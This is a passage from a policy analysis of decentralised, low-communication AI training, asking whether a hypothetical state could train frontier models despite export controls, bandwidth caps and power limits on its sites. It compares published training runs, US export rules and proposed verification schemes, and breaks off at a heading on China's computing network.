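Each contributor to the internet runs had a handful of chips. The two other runs in the table are closer to the haven's position, because in each, one company operated all the sites and had links of several gigabits a second. Google DeepMind (2026) used sites within the United States. The AI company Core Automation reported a run in November 2026 on two sites about 9,000 miles apart, nearly three-quarters of the maximum distance between two points on the Earth's surface.

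Distance hardly matters if the sites merge only every few minutes, since a signal takes at least 70 milliseconds to travel 9,000 miles of fibre one way. The line's capacity matters more. Core Automation's model has about 32 billion weights, so a full 16-bit gradient is 512 gigabits and would take 20 seconds to send at 25 gigabits a second. Ordinary data parallelism would need that exchange at every step. If the two sites instead merged once every hundred steps at 4 bits a value, each merge would take about 5 seconds, a negligible delay. The haven's trillion-weight model is about 30 times larger, and merging its five sites over the same line would take a little over 4 minutes, still well within its 15 minutes of local training.

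Companies with large data centres have split the training of much bigger models across sites. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-weight Nemotron-4 on two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, with about 1,500 chips in each, and kept more than 96% of the speed of the same number of chips in one place. According to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?*, Microsoft's linked campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta are about as far apart. Training at scale over network lines that any business can rent remains unusual.

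### The gap to the frontier

Training Covenant-72B took about a thousandth of the computing that Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, the largest run it knew of in 2025. Such estimates are uncertain because most developers publish no figures. But even if a developer could reach the frontier with 10^26 FLOP, a fifth of the Grok 4 estimate, that would still be about 200 times the computing used for Covenant-72B.

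The network that trained Covenant-72B was even smaller relative to a big campus. In each 20-minute period, its 20 contributors each processed 30 batches of about 390,000 tokens each. That comes to about 8 × 10^16 useful operations a second, less than 1/3,000 of what Microsoft's site near Atlanta can do. Epoch AI gives a speed of 9 × 10^17, or about 1/300 of the Atlanta site's, but this appears to be too high by a factor of ten. Its later comparison with volunteer computing also works only with the lower figure.

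The gap between decentralised and frontier training runs has been shrinking. Epoch AI counts a 600,000-fold increase in the size of decentralised runs since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier runs have grown about 5-fold a year. If both trends continued from December 2025, decentralised runs would catch up in about five and a half years, in the middle of 2031.

That trend starts with very small projects, though, which can grow quickly. INTELLECT-1 appeared in December 2024, and Covenant-72B appeared 15 months later with 8 times the compute, an increase of only about 5-fold a year. Two runs are too few to establish a trend, but if that were the current rate, decentralised training would only be keeping pace with the frontier.

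### Can volunteers gather enough chips?

Epoch AI doesn't expect bandwidth to limit these projects. INTELLECT-1 used only two ways of reducing traffic. Sending 4-bit instead of 8-bit values, and only a quarter of them, would allow a model 8 times larger on the same connections. Since a larger model also needs more text, the run would use 64 times the computing. Training during the merges would allow the model to double in size again and the computing to quadruple. Together these steps would take a run like INTELLECT-1 to about 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI warns that many of the techniques are untested at scale or in combination, and expects some to fail. Covenant-72B has since confirmed part of the estimate, with a model seven times larger than INTELLECT-1 and much shorter merges.

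The harder problem for a volunteer project is getting the chips. Epoch AI counted about 15.7 million H100-equivalents in the world at the end of 2025, and the largest data centre had less than 2% of them. Many of the rest may be idle for long periods, but a volunteer project could get only a fraction of them, and nobody knows how large that fraction is. Epoch AI uses two older networks to estimate it.

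The first is Folding@home, in which volunteers lend their computers to simulate how proteins move. At its peak it reached 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second, more than the world's 500 fastest supercomputers combined. At that rate, a 100-day training run would total about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, in the range of GPT-4 and Llama 3. This comparison is generous, because Folding@home could give each computer a separate piece of work, whereas a training run has to merge everyone's results. If 10,000 copies really do make training six times less efficient, the run would be equivalent to about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP at a single site, only seven times Covenant-72B's total.

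Bitcoin gives the upper estimate. Epoch AI values the Bitcoin network's machines and buildings at about $30 billion, by multiplying the network's speed by one mining company's building costs per unit of speed. The machines are useless for AI because they can do only one kind of calculation, but $30 billion would buy AI chips and buildings on the scale of a gigawatt. That would be enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP, well beyond the frontier when Epoch AI wrote. Bitcoin shows that strangers will build infrastructure on this scale if a network pays them reliably.

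From these two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could grow 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs, train models with 50 to 5,000 times the computing. It says current growth could continue for three to six years. At the current rate of 20-fold a year, however, a 50-fold increase takes only 16 months and a 5,000-fold increase less than three years. Either growth will slow or these projects will reach their limits sooner than Epoch AI suggests. Both possibilities support its main conclusion that decentralised projects are unlikely to match frontier computing this decade. The richest companies have little reason to help, since they can build data centres that train more efficiently.

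People who build or support these networks see it differently. Brukhman (2026), in *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race*, describes independent contributors as a third competitor in a race usually seen as between the US and China, and says they are closing the gap faster than either. He argues that China's open models, which many American startups rely on, have an economic problem that decentralised training could solve, and that the eventual winner may not be a country. The Covenant team argues more practically that scattered chips can be cheaper than those in a purpose-built cluster, and that a network that pays for useful work and lets anyone join can bring them together.

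Covenant-72B gives this answer some support. At least 70 contributors took part over the run, and about 24 were active at any one time, more than the 20 that each merge could accept. Newcomers usually replaced those who left. But 24 contributors with eight chips each is about 200 chips, fewer than the team had planned for. Payment has solved the problem of replacing people who drop out, but it hasn't yet attracted hundreds of thousands of chips. The "frontier-scale models" Brukhman describes are much larger than anything these networks had trained by March 2026.

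Even Prime Intellect, which is committed to decentralised training, evidently found a cluster better for a larger training run. After training INTELLECT-1, and then INTELLECT-2 using answers from more than 800 machines, the company trained INTELLECT-3 on a larger scale in a single centralised cluster.

Projects that stay behind the frontier can still matter for regulation. Epoch AI notes that rules enforced through large data centres can't reach models small enough for these networks to train, and expects such models to get larger as chips and methods improve.

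### A state that already owns the chips

Epoch AI's doubts concern people who have to assemble a network from other people's hardware. The hypothetical haven already owns its chips, so it doesn't have to persuade or pay anyone to join. Those chips perform about 500 times as many useful operations per second as Covenant's network and 16 times as many as Folding@home at its peak.

A haven is also in a better technical position than the volunteers, because it needs only 5 copies of the model instead of 17 or 10,000 and so should waste less computing on merging. In a separate study of companies with their own sites, Epoch AI concluded that a run drawing 10 gigawatts could work across 23 sites on a fibre network 4,800 kilometres long. Epoch AI's optimistic argument, that slow links probably won't prevent much larger runs, therefore applies to a haven, while its pessimistic argument applies only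 if the haven has too few chips.

The haven's run would still be a large step beyond what has been tested. Its model is 14 times the size of Covenant-72B and needs about 740 times as much computation to train. Its sites would merge their changes to the model about as often, every 15 minutes instead of every 20, but each site would have 20,000 chips instead of eight, and its changes would take up 4 terabits instead of 16 gigabits. No published run has connected sites of that size over leased lines.

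Nobody has yet trained on a very large number of chips over slow links, possibly because nobody has needed to. A company that can afford 100,000 chips can also afford good fibre between its campuses, which avoids the efficiency loss. The groups that do train over slow links can't afford many chips. A haven cut off from fast networking equipment would be the first operator with both a large stock of chips and a strong reason to use slow links, so the lack of a precedent is only weak evidence that training this way would fail.

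## What a restriction on networking equipment would still stop

How well a haven could manage without fast networking equipment depends on which equipment other states withhold. A large training run uses links between sites, across a building and inside a rack. With low-communication training, ordinary slow lines can largely replace the links between sites. They can also replace a building's network, but this wastes a lot of computing. They are almost useless as a replacement for the links inside a rack.

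### Long-distance equipment

For ordinary training, each of the haven's five sites would have to send at least 2.8 terabits a second. That takes dedicated fibre with modern optical equipment at both ends, and exporting states could refuse to sell that equipment. If the sites instead merge their copies of the model every 100 steps and send 4-bit values, each needs about 7 gigabits a second. A leased line can carry that, using the sort of equipment that already handles a country's internet traffic. The lines run inside the haven, so no foreign telecom company has to agree.

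Low-communication training is less efficient, by a factor of about 1.37 for five copies of the model under Epoch AI's naive rule. The haven incurs this loss only if something else, such as a limit on power, keeps it from putting all its chips on one campus, where it would need no long-distance links.

To do more damage, other states would have to make the haven's ordinary lines much slower. At 1 gigabit a second, a merge would take an hour and 47 minutes, so the sites could merge about every 710 steps. Researchers have tried gaps of that length only on small models. At 100 megabits a second, merges would be 7,100 steps apart, far more than in any published test. The ban would have to hold a campus with 20,000 chips to roughly the speed of a household connection. Refusing to sell new equipment can't slow a country's lines that much if it already has a working telecom network.

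### Switches and optics inside a building

Chips in a large data centre communicate through layers of switches. Optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light and back, connect the switches over fibre. If the haven has none of this equipment and can't buy any, its fast links end at the edge of each rack, and each rack becomes a separate site.

A rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips has the capacity of about 164 H100s, so if the haven used Blackwells, its 100,000 H100-equivalents would fill about 610 racks. Each rack would train its own copy of the model on about 98,000 tokens per step, and a local step would still take 9 seconds. With so many copies, the ring factor is close to 2, so each rack would send about 8 terabits at each merge, or 9 gigabits a second on average. Ordinary data parallelism between the same racks would require each to send 3.6 terabits a second.

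Ethernet equipment has been able to carry 10 gigabits a second since a 2002 standard, so withholding the newest switches and optics wouldn't keep the racks from merging. To prevent that, a ban would have to cover equipment that offices, hospitals and banks use everywhere. The leased lines between the five campuses wouldn't have to be faster either, because the racks on each campus can add up their changes locally and send one total.

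The ban wastes computing. For 610 copies, the naive rule gives an efficiency loss by a factor of 610^0.195, or about 3.5, which makes the haven's run equivalent to a single-site run of 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP. That is about 60% less than the haven could achieve with five well-equipped campuses. It could make up the loss by training for 350 days instead of 100. Buying more racks would be an inefficient way to do so, because each rack adds another copy and increases the loss. To match a single campus of 100,000 H100-equivalents, the haven would need about 2,900 racks, with a combined capacity of 470,000 H100-equivalents.

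The factor of 3.5 could easily be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. Nobody has published a run with 610 copies, and the rule's estimate was already far too low for standard DiLoCo with 64 copies.

A rack also limits the size of the model, because each rack has to hold a full copy. *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design by the company Lucid Computing for checking what data centres do, puts the memory of a 72-chip rack at 13.5 terabytes. The haven's trillion-weight model doesn't quite fit, since it takes up 14 to 16 terabytes at 14 to 16 bytes per weight. It would fit if the haven stored some values at lower precision (Lucid considers 8 bytes per weight possible, though aggressive) or moved some of them to the rack's ordinary memory, which raises the total to 30.5 terabytes. The copy of the last merged weights and the outer optimiser's running total, which take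 up another 8 terabytes, would also have to go in ordinary memory.

A much larger model wouldn't fit in one rack, so the haven would have to spread each copy over several racks in a pipeline. Lucid estimates that Anthropic's Fable has 6 trillion weights, which would take 48 terabytes even at 8 bytes each. If the haven split its own model across a pipeline of two racks, they would need about 9 gigabits a second in each direction between them, and each rack would need another 4.4 for merging. That is more than one 10-gigabit link can carry but well within the capacity of two. Pairing the racks would also halve the number of copies and lower the naive loss to about 3.

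The ban thus becomes less effective with every few racks the haven joins using old or second-hand switches. Groups of ten racks would bring the number of copies down to 61 and the loss to 2.2. The ban would affect older chips more. H100s usually come in servers of eight, which share 640 gigabytes of memory. A server cut off from the others could train a model of at most 46 billion weights, and the haven would have 12,500 copies.

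### Links sold with the chips

Low-communication training reduces the traffic between copies of the model but not within a copy. The chips in a rack still have to combine partial results many times in every step, often every few milliseconds. A single Blackwell chip has about 188 gigabytes of memory, enough to train about 13 billion weights, so a copy of the haven's model would have to be spread over at least 75 chips. Without the links that carry the partial results, those chips could communicate only slowly.

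| Equipment the haven lacks | Copies | Efficiency loss (naive rule) | Equivalent single-site run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, with all chips on one campus | 1 | 1 | 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Long-distance equipment | 5 | 1.37 | 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP |
| Long-distance and building equipment | 610 | 3.5 | 1.0 × 10^26 FLOP |
| All of these and the links inside racks | – | A copy no longer fits on one unit | – |

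Denying a haven these links would do more damage than denying it any other networking equipment, but they are hard to restrict separately from the chips. Part of the circuitry is on the chip itself, and Nvidia sells Blackwell racks with the connecting switches built in, so a haven that has the racks also has the links. A state that can withhold the links can usually withhold the chips too, which would do more damage. An exporting state can instead allow sales only of chips with slower links, as the United States tried to do in 2022.

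### The American limit on chip-to-chip speed

On 26 August 2022, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its A100 and forthcoming H100 chips to China or Russia. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* quotes Nvidia as saying that the requirement depended on both a chip's computing performance and its chip-to-chip speed. The general export rule that followed in October set the limit on chip-to-chip speed at 600 gigabytes a second, exactly the speed of the A100.

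A chip had to exceed both limits before the rule applied, so Nvidia only had to get under one of them. Within about two months of the August letter, it was producing the A800. AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* gives the chip's data exchange rate as 400 gigabytes a second, and HotHardware's *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* lists the other main specifications as the same or virtually unchanged. Nvidia then made the H800, a Chinese version of the H100. A Reuters source cited in Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China* put its chip-to-chip speed at about half that of the H100.

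These cuts affected only the time that chips spend exchanging data. If exchanges take up a tenth of each training step, cutting link speed by a third makes the step 5% longer, and halving it makes the step 10% longer. Programmers can avoid some of this delay by having the chips compute during the transfer. DeepSeek trained its v3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, dropped the link-speed criterion after a year. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that officials had learned that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". The new rule was based instead on total processing performance, which is trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. The limit for data-centre chips was 4,800. A chip with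 the computing power of an H100 scores about 16,000, so it exceeds the limit however slow its links are. Tom's Hardware's *US Prohibits Exports of Nvidia's A800 and H800 to China* reported the end of sales of both chips to China.

The same rule added a limit on performance density, which relates a chip's performance to its area. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* says the limit is meant to preempt "future workarounds". Officials feared that buyers would otherwise acquire a larger number of smaller chips and combine them. That fear makes sense only if buyers can connect the chips well enough to train on them, so by 2023 the bureau was already assuming that a restriction on links wouldn't hold.

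Nobody needed low-communication training to get around the 2022 limit, because it was so close to the chips' normal speed that ordinary engineering was enough. At 400 gigabytes a second, a single A800 had hundreds of times the bandwidth that the haven's racks would need for merging. The episode is good evidence against a limit that leaves chips most of their speed, but weak evidence about limits thousands of times lower, which work differently.

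### American controls in late 2026

As of November 2026, US export rules covered networking mainly through controls on chips and on how buyers use the equipment. The newest rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Its main change is to require a licence for chips going to data centres anywhere in the world that supply a lot of computing to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China. It also requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies, and formally cancels a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the government never enforced.

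These controls cover advanced chips and products that contain them, including a Blackwell rack and its internal links. An operator can't avoid them by placing sites far apart. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the requirement for data centres applies above a total processing performance of 12 million, counted either at one data centre or across "linked data centers". That is about 750 H100s, or fewer than five Blackwell racks. Data centres count as linked if a network lets them share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Sites that merge copies of one model seem to meet that description, although nobody has yet tested it in a dispute. This improves on the American reporting rule of 2023, which counted only the chips in a single data centre.

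An older control can also apply to some networking equipment. It restricts listed kinds of chips, computers and components meant for building or running a supercomputer in Macau or an embargoed country. The 2023 text defines a supercomputer as a system capable of 100 petaflops at double precision or 200 at single precision (a petaflop is 10^15 operations a second) within 41,600 cubic feet, about the volume of three or four family houses. Around 3,000 H100s would reach the single-precision figure. One company asked whether networking equipment for a supercomputer maker's office network would need a licence. The Bureau of Industry and Security answered that the rule didn't cover equipment with no part in making or running the supercomputer, but told exporters to check. Switches that connect the supercomputer's own chips do help run it, so they would need a licence if they are of a listed kind.

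The bureau also explained that the definition is meant for thousands of processor cores in one location with a high-speed interconnect, and that computers joined over long distances through the internet do not count as supercomputers. The control therefore fits a conventional campus well but is poorly suited to a group of small sites that merge their work every 15 minutes, unless one of the sites is big enough to qualify alone. It also applies only to countries the United States has listed, so a haven elsewhere would be free of it until Washington added the country.

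### Caps that allow use but not training

Limits on bandwidth could also be used inside data centres whose operators have agreed to inspection. Parties to an agreement might want to let these data centres keep running existing models but not train new ones. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, credit Kulp and colleagues (2024) with the idea of a "fixed set", a small group of chips with fast links to one another that the owner can't easily connect to other chips.

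Such a group receives text and sends text back, and it can answer users' questions without communicating with other groups that hold the same model. In training, the groups have to combine what they have learned. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate the difference in traffic for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. If a training step takes 10 seconds, each copy of the model has to send and receive 1.3 terabytes per step, or roughly 100 gigabytes a second. A rack of 72 chips that answers users at full speed handles at most 10,000 tokens a second per chip. At 2 bytes a token, that is 1.4 megabytes a second, many thousands of times less than in training.

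Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea in July 2026 on two servers with two A100 chips each and a link of 100 gigabits a second between them. A small program on each server recorded the traffic. During ordinary training of Llama 3.1 8B, a model with 8 billion weights, and of a small mixture-of-experts model, the servers exchanged 2 to 3 gigabytes a second. Answering questions in text used about 10 kilobytes a second. Generating images used the most after training, with peaks of 700 kilobytes a second. Generating video used less than images because the chips worked longer on each result. Sarbakysh and Moskvin therefore proposed a limit of 1 megabyte a second.

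They then trained the 8-billion-weight model with DiLoCo, merging every 500 steps. The total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, and the link carried no traffic for most of the run. But each exchange was still large. At each merge the servers exchanged 150 to 200 megabytes a second, at least 150 times the limit, which set off the alert.

That result holds for the simplest version of the method. Streaming DiLoCo spreads the traffic over time and sends fewer bits, so its peaks are lower. Lower peaks would be harder for the alert to detect, so the restriction would depend more on the cap as a physical limit on traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin expect that a hard limit of 1 megabyte a second would keep forbidden training from finishing in a reasonable time, but they report no training run under such a limit. Their totals support this for ordinary training, which would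 need 116 days to send its 10 terabytes. The DiLoCo run would need only 28 hours to send its 100 gigabytes, so a hard cap would do little more than delay training for a model this small.

### What a cap does to a large model

The delay grows with the size of the model. The table shows how long a group would take to send one complete update at 4 bits per weight, under the limit from the July test and under the looser limit of 125 megabytes (1 gigabit) a second that Lucid recommends for a rack of 72 chips.

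| Weights | Size of a 4-bit update | At 1 MB/s | At 125 MB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 4 gigabytes | 67 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 72 billion (Covenant-72B) | 36 gigabytes | 10 hours | 5 minutes |
| 1 trillion (the haven's model) | 500 gigabytes | 5.8 days | 67 minutes |
| 6 trillion | 3 terabytes | 35 days | 6.7 hours |

If the haven's 610 racks were in inspected data centres and each rack's link were capped at 1 megabyte a second, one update of the haven's model would take about six days to send and another six to receive if the link handled one direction at a time. Even with both directions working at once, a merge among hundreds of racks would take nearly 12 days, because each rack has to send almost two updates' worth of data. A 100-day run would have room for eight merges instead of 9,600, with 111,000 local steps between merges, so each rack would in effect be training alone.

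In 100 days, one of the haven's racks alone performs about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP, slightly more than it took to train Covenant-72B. The cap would not prevent that, as Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge. It would stop an operator from combining hundreds of racks into a run at the frontier. An agreement meant to also prevent runs the size of Covenant-72B would have to make the groups smaller or add other checks.

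Under the looser cap of 125 megabytes a second, a merge would take the haven's racks a little over two hours, so they could merge about every 890 steps. That interval is within the range that Douillard and colleagues tested in 2023, though on a tiny model. This cap therefore doesn't reliably prevent low-communication training if a rack can hold the model. Lucid relies instead on limiting memory, giving each group only enough to run current models. Its example is an operator who wants to train a model ten times larger, with 60 trillion weights. Each copy would need the memory of 36 to 71 racks, and the intermediate results passed between those racks would have to cross the capped links at every step. DiLoCo wouldn't help, because this traffic is inside a copy.

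Lucid Computing estimates that such a run would need at least 350 times as much chip time as an unrestricted one. This is partly because the design also sends users' requests to racks at random, which makes it hard to pass results along a chosen chain. The company produced these figures with an AI research tool and hasn't yet built the system. The figures also assume that operators can compress intermediate results at most about four- to eightfold. Ramasinghe and colleagues achieved 100-fold compression, although only on models with up to 8 billion weights, so 350 isn't a dependable minimum. Lucid makes no claim about models that fit in one rack.

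A busy rack may have legitimate reasons to exceed the tighter limit of 1 megabyte a second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 megabytes a second for a rack writing text. Lucid's worst-case estimate, which allows for the overhead of internet protocols and for users who upload many pictures, is 30 to 60 megabytes a second. Loading two terabytes of model weights would take 23 days at 1 megabyte a second, so inspectors would have to grant an exception, perhaps after checking the weights on a server they trust. An agreement could set tighter caps for racks that handle only text, but this would mean telling operators which services they may run where.

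Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their test settles little. They used four chips and an 8-billion-weight model. In a commercial data centre, dozens of chips may share the work of answering one question, and researchers run many kinds of experiments that are neither training nor ordinary use. They also call their prototype "trivially spoofable" because the monitoring software ran on the operator's own machines, where a dishonest operator could have falsified its reports. Separate hardware that the inspectors trust would be harder to spoof, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin mention that another group, Amodo, built a prototype limiter on dedicated network processors at about the same time.

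Reinforcement learning may be the more lasting difficulty. At 1 megabyte a second, a training site would take five and a half hours to send out a 20-gigabyte update of the haven's model. At INTELLECT-2's pace, the groups that write answers would then be about 15 steps behind, well beyond the delays researchers have tested. The operator could wait longer between steps, which would make the run slow but still possible. The cap wouldn't apply to a model small enough to train within one group. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave open whether interconnect limits can prevent this kind of training.

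### Inspected sites and unknown ones

Enforcing a bandwidth cap requires inspectors on site. They have to establish which chips belong to each group, install the limiter or check the existing one, and make sure no other cable or radio link leads out of the group. Lucid's plan includes cameras, locked enclosures for the machines and unannounced inspections. With that access, low-communication training is a manageable problem, because inspectors can set the cap hundreds or thousands of times below what a large merge requires and lower it further if the methods improve.

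None of this is possible at an undetected site, where the owner decides how fast the links are. At a haven's known sites, it would be possible only if the government let inspectors in, and a state outside the agreement has no duty to do so. Outsiders could still try to recognise training from the traffic on the lines between sites, but this wouldn't slow the traffic down. Caps in member states would affect a haven only indirectly, by making it impractical to add rented chips in those states to a large run.

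The limit would bind a haven directly only if it were already built into the chips when they arrived, as in the design for pre-authorised groups that Sastry and colleagues describe. It would then apply wherever the chips went, including at hidden sites. But it would have to survive for years under an owner with a strong incentive to remove it, and it would not affect chips the haven already has.

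## What a limit on power at one site would still stop

Outsiders can also restrict a site's electricity, and some of these restrictions require no inspection. A large campus takes power from the high-voltage grid through its own substation, where transformers lower the voltage. If the local grid lacks spare capacity, the utility has to build new lines or the operator has to generate power on site, usually with gas turbines. This is slow even where everyone cooperates. In the United States, utilities take more than 55 months to process a request for 200 megawatts or more, according to Epoch AI. Only a few companies make the largest gas turbines, so exporting states could delay a haven much longer by refusing to sell to it.

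Splitting a run across sites lowers the power each site needs but not the total. Low-communication training raises the total, because the chips have to run longer to reach the same quality.

### The haven's electricity

Sastry and colleagues' figure of 25 megawatts for 20,000 H100s comes to 1.25 kilowatts per chip for the servers alone. Epoch AI usually adds 10% for other computing equipment, then 35% for cooling and other building loads, which would bring the total to almost 1.9 kilowatts per H100. Newer chips need less power for the same work. A rack of 72 Blackwells draws 132 kilowatts, or 196 with the same additions, and does the work of about 164 H100s, so it needs 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. A haven with a third of its capacity in H100s and the rest in Blackwells would need about 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

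At 1.4 kilowatts each, the haven's 100,000 H100-equivalents draw 140 megawatts, about as much as 110,000 households. If they were divided equally among five sites, each site would draw 28 megawatts. The draw per site would be 24 megawatts with only Blackwells and about 37 with only H100s.

Meta has a similar cluster. Lockwood (2026), in *Meta's GB200 cluster*, lists 83,000 Blackwell chips in five buildings of 30 megawatts each. Those chips equal about 190,000 H100s, almost twice the haven's capacity. Even if the 150 megawatts exclude cooling, Meta gets more computing from each megawatt than the haven does. A limit set in megawatts therefore allows more computing with each generation of chips.

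A 100-day run on one campus at full power uses 336 gigawatt-hours. If the haven used five sites on leased lines and lost efficiency by the rule-of-thumb factor of 1.37, it would train for 137 days and use 460 gigawatt-hours. With the pessimistic factor of 1.9, it would use about 640.

The extra energy would add little to the cost. Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) gives a price of about 5 US cents per kilowatt-hour in Inner Mongolia. At that price the additional 124 gigawatt-hours would cost about $6 million, compared with about $1.8 billion for 610 Blackwell racks at Epoch AI's figure of $3 million each. The limit would be a bigger obstacle to a haven that wanted the result quickly. To finish in 100 days with no site above 28 megawatts, it would need eight sites and 224 megawatts in total.

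The next table shows what happens if outsiders somehow hold each site to a lower power limit. It assumes the same 100,000 H100-equivalents on slow lines and uses Epoch AI's rule of thumb for the efficiency loss.

| Limit per site | Sites | Days to match one campus | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 100 | 336 GWh |
| 28 MW | 5 | 137 | 460 GWh |
| 10 MW | 14 | 167 | 560 GWh |
| 1 MW | 140 | 262 | 880 GWh |

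The last row is very uncertain, because nobody has published a training run with 140 copies of a large model. A limit of 1 megawatt, about what 800 households use, would also apply to many ordinary factories and hospitals. Any limit high enough to leave normal industry alone would delay the haven's model by months but not prevent it.

### Ordinary training between campuses

A haven with dedicated fibre can avoid most of this loss, because its sites can exchange exact gradients at every step and lose only the time the chips spend waiting.

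In NVIDIA's test with the 340-billion-weight Nemotron-4, that loss was small. The company first trained on 3,072 chips in one data centre in Chicago, then on the same number split equally between Chicago and Ashburn, Virginia, about 1,000 kilometres away. A signal took 21 milliseconds to make the round trip. Each data centre added up its own gradients first, and the software sent the totals in chunks while the chips were still computing. Across the two sites, the chips used 49% of their capacity for useful arithmetic, compared with 51% in the single data centre, and the ratio of the two gives the figure of "over 96%". At that speed, the haven's run would take 104 days and use 350 gigawatt-hours.

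Chinese companies report similar results. According to *China Telecom Completes Pilot Commercial Deployment of LLM Distributed Training*, the state telecom operator trained a model with 177 billion weights on 1,024 chips over a 500-kilometre fibre loop between Beijing and Tianjin, at 97% to 99% of single-site performance. The link carried 3.2 terabits a second, 1/32 of the capacity on the computing side. In *Real-World Validation of Long-Haul Cross-Datacenter Network for Large Language Model Training*, Lei, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured a 3% performance loss with 1,024 chips in two data centres 120 kilometres apart.

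These companies all have a stake in the result, and their tests used a few thousand chips at most. But adding chips at each site doesn't increase the traffic between sites if the time per step stays the same. The haven's dense model needs an average of 2.8 terabits a second out of each site, so even China Telecom's link could carry it, with little capacity to spare.

### Ten gigawatts on 23 sites

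The most detailed plan for escaping a limit on power at one site is Epoch AI's 2025 study of a training run drawing 10 gigawatts, more than the largest power plant in the United States can produce. Epoch AI picked 23 gas power plants in the eastern half of the country, each with roughly 300 to 800 megawatts to spare, and imagined a data centre beside each one, all connected by a 4,800-kilometre fibre ring.

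The run would train a mixture-of-experts model with 72 trillion weights on about 3.7 million Blackwell chips. Epoch AI estimated that such a run could use batches of 1.1 billion tokens, with each step taking about 5 seconds. It wanted the gradient exchange to take at most a twentieth of a step, or 250 milliseconds. Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the ring, and links of 6 petabits a second would send the gradient, about 1.1 petabits, in another 190 milliseconds. The exchange would therefore finish just within the limit, adding at most five days to a 100-day run even if the chips sat idle during it.

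Fibre is a small part of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that each kilometre would cost about $53,000 for burying the cable and $6,700 for the cable, or roughly $290 million for the ring. Switches would add $120 million. The fibre and switches together would cost less than 1% of what the buildings would cost without chips.

The study warns that permits for building fibre across state lines would be complex, but it gives no construction time, which would help in judging how long a power limit would delay a haven. Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros (2024), in *Multi-Datacenter Training*, attribute most of the cost of new routes to permits and digging, so a thousand fibre pairs cost only slightly more than two hundred. They add that builders of roads, railways and power lines often lay fibre alongside and leave much of it unused. A haven with unused fibre between its sites can use it by adding optical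 equipment at the ends and amplifiers every 60 to 100 kilometres, but a haven without it has to dig.

Burying cable costs a small operator more relative to the cost of its racks. If the haven's five sites lay on a 1,500-kilometre ring, burying the cable would cost about $80 million at Epoch AI's price. The haven could still afford that, but it is 4% of what its racks cost, while the fibre in the 10-gigawatt plan costs 0.2% as much as the racks.

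Epoch AI doubts that these power plants would be ready to provide so much capacity, and nobody has built anything like this ring. Epoch AI also expects companies to prefer single campuses as long as they can get the power, because every additional site brings new permits and new ways for the run to fail. It claims that a utility's refusal to supply one multi-gigawatt site is unlikely to hold back AI much. The arithmetic supports this claim for an operator with many power stations to choose from.

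### What companies had joined by late 2026

Meta has published the most about training across buildings. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 in several. Links between buildings had between a third and an eighth of the capacity of the links inside them, and carried 11% of the traffic. No single location can power enough chips for the next runs, so they have to spread over regions that may be more than 200 kilometres apart.

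Li and colleagues consider only "lossless" ways of reducing traffic between buildings, so that model developers don't have to hunt for errors the network caused. Lossless methods leave the training result unchanged, which excludes DiLoCo.

An earlier Meta project shows how much work an operator will do to pool power. Converge Digest reports that the company emptied five neighbouring data centres, moved their work elsewhere and dug new fibre trenches to run 129,000 H100s as one cluster. Prometheus, Meta's first gigawatt cluster, is much bigger. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) puts the capacity between a pair of regions at 16 to 48 petabits a second, thousands of times what each of the haven's sites needs. The first phase was running by October 2026, and *Inside Prometheus* (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026) presents it as part of the infrastructure behind Meta's Muse models.

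Other large companies had started earlier. Patel and colleagues reported in 2024 that Google had trained Gemini 1 Ultra in several data centres and was linking campuses 15 to 50 miles apart in Iowa and Nebraska. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* quotes Patel as saying that Microsoft had signed fibre deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres.

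By late 2026 smaller customers could also buy multi-site clusters ready-made. *WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that presents two data centres 83 kilometres apart as a single cluster. It runs on 12 strands of dark fibre, which a telecom company has laid but not put into use. *Zayo & Nvidia boost US fibre for AI infrastructure* (Mitchell, 2026) reports plans for more than 8,000 miles of new American fibre for AI.

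### China's computing network

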